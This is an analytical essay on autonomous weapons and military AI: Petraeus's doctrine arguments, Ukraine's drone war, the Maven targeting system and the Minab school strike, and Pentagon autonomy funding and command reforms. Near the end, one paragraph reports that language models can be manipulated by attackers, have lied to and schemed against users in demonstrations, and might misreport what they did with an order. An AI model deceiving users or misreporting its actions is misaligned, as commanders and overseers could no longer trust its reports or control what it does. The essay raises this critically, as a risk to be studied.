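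Missile defence is a precedent, but a less reassuring one than Petraeus implies. Its operators face few kinds of target, most of them unlike anything civilian. Even so, American Patriot batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A drone looking for soldiers in a village has a much harder task, because it must tell soldiers from farmers, and soldiers who are fighting from those who are trying to surrender.

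By late 2026 fully autonomous attack was still the exception in Ukraine. The drone crews that CSIS describes still flew their drones remotely, with some help from software. Manufacturers' claims can suggest greater autonomy. In January 2024, for example, the Russian company Kalashnikov unveiled what Ferguson calls a "supposedly jam-proof autonomous attack drone". Petraeus has been right about the direction so far, but his forecast can't be tested against a date because he said only "eventually".

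Swarms were further off still. In a swarm, the machines coordinate with one another so that one person can direct the whole group, whereas Ukraine's millions of drones mostly need several people each. In a 2023 conversation with Bergen, Petraeus described swarms as part of a possible war in the Indo-Pacific and contrasted them with the fairly basic Iranian drones that Russia was then launching at Ukraine. One obstacle is that the members of a swarm have to communicate, and if they do so by radio, an enemy can jam them, which is the problem autonomy was meant to solve. Another is that swarms are hard to predict. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* records the concern that interactions inside a swarm, or between two opposing ones, could escalate a conflict in ways nobody planned.

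Bradshaw illustrates AI warfare with the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020. A machine gun in a parked pickup truck, with a camera and facial-recognition technology, shot him on a country road. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi reported in The New York Times in 2021 that a sniper in another country fired the gun over a satellite link, and that AI corrected for the signal delay and the truck's movement. If so, the gun was remotely controlled rather than autonomous. Bradshaw also reports the book's caution that "unmanned" drones need large numbers of people at bases elsewhere.

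### Whether machine wars would be cheaper or cleaner

Ferguson accepts that armies should develop unmanned weapons but objects to using them as a reason to have fewer soldiers. Britain's army shrank from 109,600 to 76,950 between 2000 and the mid-2020s, while spending on unmanned systems surged. He argues that wars between machines would be easier to start, harder to finish and just as messy for civilians. In a war for survival between equally advanced countries, he expects the machines to wear each other down until only large numbers of people can settle the war. Killing people would remain the aim, because human suffering does most to break an enemy's political will.

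The war in Ukraine supports much of this. Drones there have hit hundreds of thousands of people, and the war was still going on nearly five years after the invasion. The war is also the best evidence for Ferguson's critics, because cheap drones have helped a smaller army hold off a larger one, and Ukraine would surely be worse off without them. His claim that machines make wars easier to start is harder to test. Russia invaded in 2022 with about 150,000 soldiers and an old-fashioned armoured force, so the war does not show that drones made anyone more willing to start it.

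Ferguson's view is closer to that of *Conflict* than the passage on killing machines suggests. Petraeus and Roberts say much the same as he does about the high-tech forces of the 1990s, and O'Neal reports that they tell readers to look to history and not rely too heavily on new technology. Griffin likewise finds that the lessons they stress for future wars come from history. The book's historical chapters thus give readers reason to distrust the kind of prediction made in its central passage. The two views are compatible if AI changes how armies fight without removing the need for soldiers and sound strategy, but that is a more modest forecast than an "entirely new way of war".

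Martin (2023), a former British Army officer, thinks AI could change the nature of war itself. In his book *How to Fight a War* he argues that strategy rests on emotions that all human commanders share. For instance, a ruse works by playing on the enemy commander's pride. An AI in command would have no pride to exploit, and might fight in ways that no human opponent could understand. His argument depends on AI making the strategic decisions, which he did not expect for some time.

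The best reply is that someone must still decide what the war is for. Martin assumes that the AI's only goal would be to win, but winning might mean taking a capital, holding a border or forcing a government to negotiate, and choosing among these is political. As long as people make that choice, and people suffer the results, war remains political and violent even if machines plan the campaign. The reply is weaker if AI also influences the choice. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders think about, prepare for and decide to go to war. If a president relies on a machine's estimate of a quick victory, that estimate may in effect determine the decision, even though the president formally makes it.

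### The case for legal limits

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The second rule calls for a judgement about a particular place at a particular time. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that a designer can make that judgement months in advance, and they point out that nobody can put software on trial. Many also argue that it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill a person.

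Existing rules are looser than these arguments would require. The Center for a New American Security (2021) proposed seven principles for preserving human judgement over the use of force, intended to build on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and on eleven principles that countries adopted in 2019 under the UN convention on conventional weapons. Neither the directive nor the 2019 principles ban autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for tighter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and strict limits on the rest.

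Petraeus's "slowest machine" argument is the main reply to a ban, since a country that obeyed one might lose to a country that did not. The difficulty of verifying a ban adds to this risk. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval, and an update can change that overnight, so inspectors could not simply count the banned weapons. The argument applies much less to the Red Cross proposal, which would allow machines to shoot down missiles and drones, where speed matters most, but forbid them to target people, where the case for speed is weaker. Even so, an army whose infantry faced autonomous drones would feel pressure to use them too.

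Ferguson calls the belief that humans "in the loop" will make war ethical "a puzzling leap of faith". He points out that people in liberal democracies chose to firebomb Tokyo and drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, after careful thought and out of fear that more Americans would die otherwise. This is a good argument against expecting human control to make decisions humane, but it doesn't justify removing that control, since a machine would also carry out such an order.

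### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested human approval in practice. American forces used Palantir's Maven system, which gathers intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help find and prioritise targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

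The cause of the strike is still in dispute. US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which has an interest in the answer, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

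Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and according to Amodei a human was in the loop. If outdated intelligence was the cause, that person may have approved the strike because the system showed a military site. Approvers can catch only the errors they can see, and someone looking at the same old data as the software will tend to repeat its mistake. This can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after people using outdated maps and databases mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency.

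AI increases the number of targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had just under half an hour per target, although planners may well have approved many targets before the war began. Half an hour may be enough to confirm that a building is where the map shows it, but not to find out that its use has changed. The school was also a fixed building, so the argument that the slowest machine loses was no reason to hurry. Any pressure for speed came from the pace commanders had set for the campaign.

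Having a human make the final decision therefore guarantees less than Amodei's assurance suggests. It gives someone the chance to refuse, which is useful only if that person has the time, independent information and authority to do so. It also means that a person can be held legally responsible, as a machine cannot, but only if investigators establish who approved the strike and what that person knew. Nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not published either piece of information.

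## Getting the big ideas right for autonomous forces

If people cannot approve every attack in a war between machines, commanders have to settle most questions before sending the machines out. Petraeus spent much of 2026 arguing that the US military has not worked out how to do this. He makes the argument most fully in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay written with Isaac Flanagan, a tech entrepreneur (Autonomy Global, *$55 Billion for Autonomous Warfare*). They apply the main lesson of *Conflict*, that "the big ideas, the concepts, must arrive first", to autonomous forces. Roberts did not co-write the essay, and its proposals go well beyond the book's.

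### Command as a design problem

Many drones in Ukraine already switch to onboard software when jamming cuts the pilot's link. Petraeus and Flanagan expect "autonomy from launch" to follow. Machines would then act on their own throughout, adjusting to events and choosing among actions that a commander has authorised. Thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting can already do some of this, but millions still need a pilot.

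An attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 shows how much coordination still depends on people. Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade sent unmanned ground vehicles to lay and clear mines and fire on Russian positions, while drones watched and bombed from above. No Ukrainian soldier took part on the ground in the first assault. But the pilots, who were in separate places, watched shared video and timed their moves by hand, and the machines exchanged no data. Petraeus and Flanagan foresee formations, some as large as a battalion, in which software would do the coordinating.

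Most of the commander's work would then come before the battle. Commanders would have to define success, list what the machines may and may not do, and set the area, the time limit, the permitted targets and the conditions for calling off the attack. They would also have to decide what the machines should do if the link fails or something unforeseen happens. After launch, they could redirect or stop the formation only while they could still reach it. Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but they call autonomy a "command-design problem" because someone has to fill in advance the gaps in an order that a human subordinate would fill with experience and common sense.

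In their example, a commander lets machines strike armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The rule is sensible but hard to apply. It protects a school only if the software's map marks the building as one, and outdated intelligence may have been what went wrong in Minab. It also requires a working link to a person when jamming is most likely to have cut it. If the machine holds fire whenever it cannot reach a person, an enemy can protect tanks by parking them beside a school and jamming the area. If it fires anyway, the rule does not protect the school. Petraeus and Flanagan rightly insist that someone must decide beforehand what the machine will do, but they do not say how to decide.

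### The $54.6 billion request

Petraeus and Flanagan warn that a military that buys drones without concepts, doctrine and trained leaders will end up with "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare". The warning became concrete when the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request sought $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its office for developing autonomous systems. That is about 240 times the group's previous funding, which Inside Government Contracts puts at roughly $226 million. Drone and counter-drone items in the budget request total nearly $74 billion.

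In The Hill's *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026), the two men applaud the scale of the request but fear a repeat of what happened with the Predator, the remotely piloted aircraft that America used over Iraq and Afghanistan. The military concentrated on buying aircraft, but the shortage of trained people limited operations more than the shortage of aircraft did. Keeping one Predator patrol in the air continuously took nearly 150 people, including pilots, mechanics, linguists and analysts. Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) quotes their conclusion that a drone without doctrine, trained units and maintenance is "an asset on a spreadsheet".

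The Predator is a good precedent for the drones armies use now, most of which still need a crew, but a weaker one for autonomous formations, whose main attraction is that they would need fewer operators. These formations would still need mechanics and intelligence analysts, and probably more software engineers.

Petraeus and Flanagan say that less than 2% of the money goes to doctrine and integration, and they want Congress to reserve at least 5% for doctrine, training and force design. That would raise the amount from under $1.1 billion to at least $2.73 billion. Only the second category includes training, so part of the gap may come from the definitions. A share below 2% is also still a large sum, since even 1% would be $546 million, more than twice the group's entire previous budget.

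Writing doctrine is cheap compared with buying aircraft. It takes experienced officers with time to experiment, and Congress can't secure much of either by reserving a percentage of funds. Training costs far more, but the armed services pay for much of it from their own budgets, so the group's spending is only a rough guide to whether doctrine and training are being neglected. They also want the Pentagon to report regularly on how quickly lessons from operations reach doctrine, training and procurement. That request looks more useful because the reports would measure the learning itself.

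They also cite Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025. They say it delivered only hundreds, and they criticise it for concentrating on hardware and neglecting how the machines would fight. But the shortfall was in hardware. A better concept of how to fight might have helped the Pentagon choose what to buy, but it would not by itself have produced the missing systems.

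The request's outcome was still uncertain in late October 2026, when Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that start-up money for the Pentagon's new drone command was to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. The Senate can pass such budget bills by simple majority.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Petraeus and Flanagan complained in March 2026 that America had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations, no major command responsible for writing one, and no separate force for unmanned systems. The Pentagon moved quickly on the last point. In April, US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command, according to its *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Later that month the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised Congress a "sub-unified"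 command, one inside a larger command. By June the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to go further, with a defence bill that would permit a full combatant command with special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. It would join eleven existing combatant commands, and the Pentagon hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027 if Congress agrees, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will add its own component. At the start of December the command was still a plan. *Internal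 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that set deadlines for working out the details.

Livingstone's *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* (2026) reports that Petraeus praised the new command but also called for this change. The plan meets some of his demands. Hegseth wants the services to create specialities in autonomy with their own career paths, and Petraeus and Flanagan had asked for promotion rules that reward officers who can command software. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the command will have "service-like authorities". In America the services train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them in war, so a command that did both could write doctrine and train units to follow it.

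The new command, however, seems intended mainly to speed up buying. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, says it aims to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. Hegseth also announced a separate study of the future of warfare, led by Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. The Pentagon is designing the organisation while it studies the concept, although Petraeus wants the concept first. Musk and Luckey run companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they have a stake in the concept they recommend.

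### How far his demands have grown

Petraeus made his broadest case in *The Special Relationship in an Era of Strategic Transformation* (2026), a speech to the House of Lords on 1 September. He recalled the reforms of 2006, when the Army and Marine Corps reorganised units, changed training, bought equipment faster, built systems for spreading lessons from the field and, under his leadership, wrote a new counterinsurgency doctrine. He called those reforms "modest compared with what is required now", according to the UK Defence Journal.

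Petraeus still reasons from the four tasks in the 2023 book, starting with the right concept. His list of things to change is even older, and closely matches the one he learned as Vuono's aide around 1990. He now wants to change more at once. In 2023 he saw only glimpses of future warfare in Ukraine, but by spring 2026 he wanted Western armies to "scrap the armored battalions and replace them with a drone battalion", as Hvylya's *Petraeus calls on the US to rethink warfare* quotes him.

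That advice conflicts with his own method. He told the Lords that governments need a new concept of warfare to identify which institutional changes to make, and that America does not yet have one. Without it, he cannot know that armoured battalions should go. He may have been exaggerating to criticise armies that give a tank unit fifty drones and consider that innovation. An army that took him literally would give up its tanks because of evidence from a war in which neither side controls the air.

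In the Foreign Affairs essay, Petraeus and Flanagan also depart from the book's view that the nature of war does not change, telling militaries to rethink "the fundamental nature of war". They probably mean its character, since they still reserve political judgements and decisions about escalation for people. If they do mean its nature, Petraeus has dropped one of the book's central assumptions without explaining why.

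In the Lords speech, Petraeus urged Britain to become the first big Western country to reorganise its forces around Ukraine's example, and then to help change NATO. He called Britain "unusually well positioned" because it had recognised the Russian threat early and backed Ukraine firmly. UK Defence Journal's *Petraeus urges UK to lead NATO military overhaul* adds that he praised British plans for autonomous systems and faster procurement as a beginning.

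This is the weakest part of Petraeus's case. Britain's record on Ukraine shows good judgement in foreign policy, but that doesn't mean its government can reform its army. Petraeus concedes that the country has serious economic and fiscal constraints, but says money is rarely the greatest obstacle. A smaller force may be easier to reorganise, though he was also speaking to British legislators, who would probably welcome hearing that their country could lead. In 2026 Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, announced an AI task force that can bypass normal procurement and recruitment, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. The task force should get software to soldiers sooner, but it leaves in place the normal system, which Petraeus wants to change.

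Petraeus expects resistance from "powerful institutional, industrial, and legislative constituencies", but he has interests of his own. He is senior vice-president of RUSI, a defence think tank. In 2013 he joined KKR, an investment firm that has owned stakes in defence companies, and he later became a partner. Replacing tanks with drones would move money from some manufacturers to others. His call for more spending on doctrine would benefit investors much less, so it is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

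### Ideas from the front line

In Ukraine, Petraeus's best example of a military that changed, the soldiers who flew the drones made many of the improvements. The change did not begin with a concept from the top, and the government created the Unmanned Systems Forces only in 2024. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves credit Ukraine's speed to short supply chains, a flat culture that rewards initiative, and engineers who work beside combat units. They add that Russia, without a coherent doctrine, is learning faster than any Western institution.

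The pace of change is another problem for doctrine. According to Petraeus and Roberts, NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise a doctrine, while Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. A Ukrainian unit would therefore go through more than thirty updates during one revision. Doctrine can't cover details that change from week to week, such as which frequencies the enemy will jam, but it can still record things that last longer than a software version, such as who may authorise a strike and which units share data.

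Petraeus and Flanagan partly answer this by proposing that commanders in the field issue provisional guidance for units to test, and that the people who develop concepts work alongside those units. On this account, leaders collect ideas as much as they invent them, and the war in Iraq supports that view. In 2005 Colonel H. R. McMaster's regiment set up small outposts among the residents of Tal Afar, well before Petraeus made the practice standard in Baghdad. Petraeus's contribution was to recognise a good local idea and apply it on a much larger scale.

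Senior leaders matter most for scale, because a workshop can improve a drone but cannot create a career path, buy a million motors or make one brigade's software work with another's. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, a witness makes a similar point about Russia, whose specialised drone command buys equipment, develops tactics and trains operators. The witness credits that organisation, as well as the drones, with speeding up attacks on Ukrainian artillery and supplies. The evidence therefore supports Petraeus's view that senior leaders must reorganise their forces, but gives much less support to the idea that they must have the concept before the machines arrive.

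American officers have also started on some of this. By February 2026, the Army was teaching a leaders' course in robotic and autonomous systems at Fort Benning, and West Point's Modern War Institute had devoted an issue of its *Modern War Journal* (2026) to autonomy. A photograph from the course shows students learning to fly a drone on an FPV simulator. Petraeus and Flanagan think military schools neglect a different skill, that of stating intent and limits to a formation that flies itself.

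### Testing, trust and integration

Other analysts worry more about whether the machines will work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists testing, integration, culture and oversight among the barriers to military AI, and expects trust to determine how widely forces use it. It considers autonomous drones one of the hardest cases and suggests that solving their problems would prepare the Pentagon to use AI elsewhere. It recommends bringing technical talent into fighting units, rewarding candour and discarding failures quickly.

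Testing is difficult because the point of autonomy is to handle situations that nobody planned for, and testers can try only those they think of. Frequent updates make it harder, since a change that improves navigation may also alter how the software picks targets. In a formation, testers must also check how the machines affect one another. Command design depends on the results, because a commander can safely delegate only what the software does reliably. A concept written before testing may assign machines a job they cannot do. The concept and the tests therefore have to develop together, and Petraeus and Flanagan allow for this by asking for experiments that feed back into the concept.

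Integration means getting drones, sensors and command systems from many manufacturers to share data. CSIS considers the software that selects targets and directs forces more central to autonomous warfare than the drones, and says Ukraine and Russia already use such software in the field. This supports Petraeus and Flanagan's view that drones alone are not enough. It also means that part of what militaries need besides drones is software, which doctrine cannot replace.

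A Foreign Policy article (2026) warns that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fail in unfamiliar ways, that attackers can manipulate them, and that some have lied to and schemed against their users in demonstrations. Most drones do not need such a model to follow a tank. The danger would be greater if commanders used one to turn their intent into instructions for a whole formation, because even a precise order would not protect them if the model misreported what it did with the order.

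TechSpot reports that American forces recently came close to intercepting a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as material for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when officials found the error. Clear orders and a sound concept would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the information. The officials were able to stop the interception because they still had time to check the report and could reach the force they had sent.
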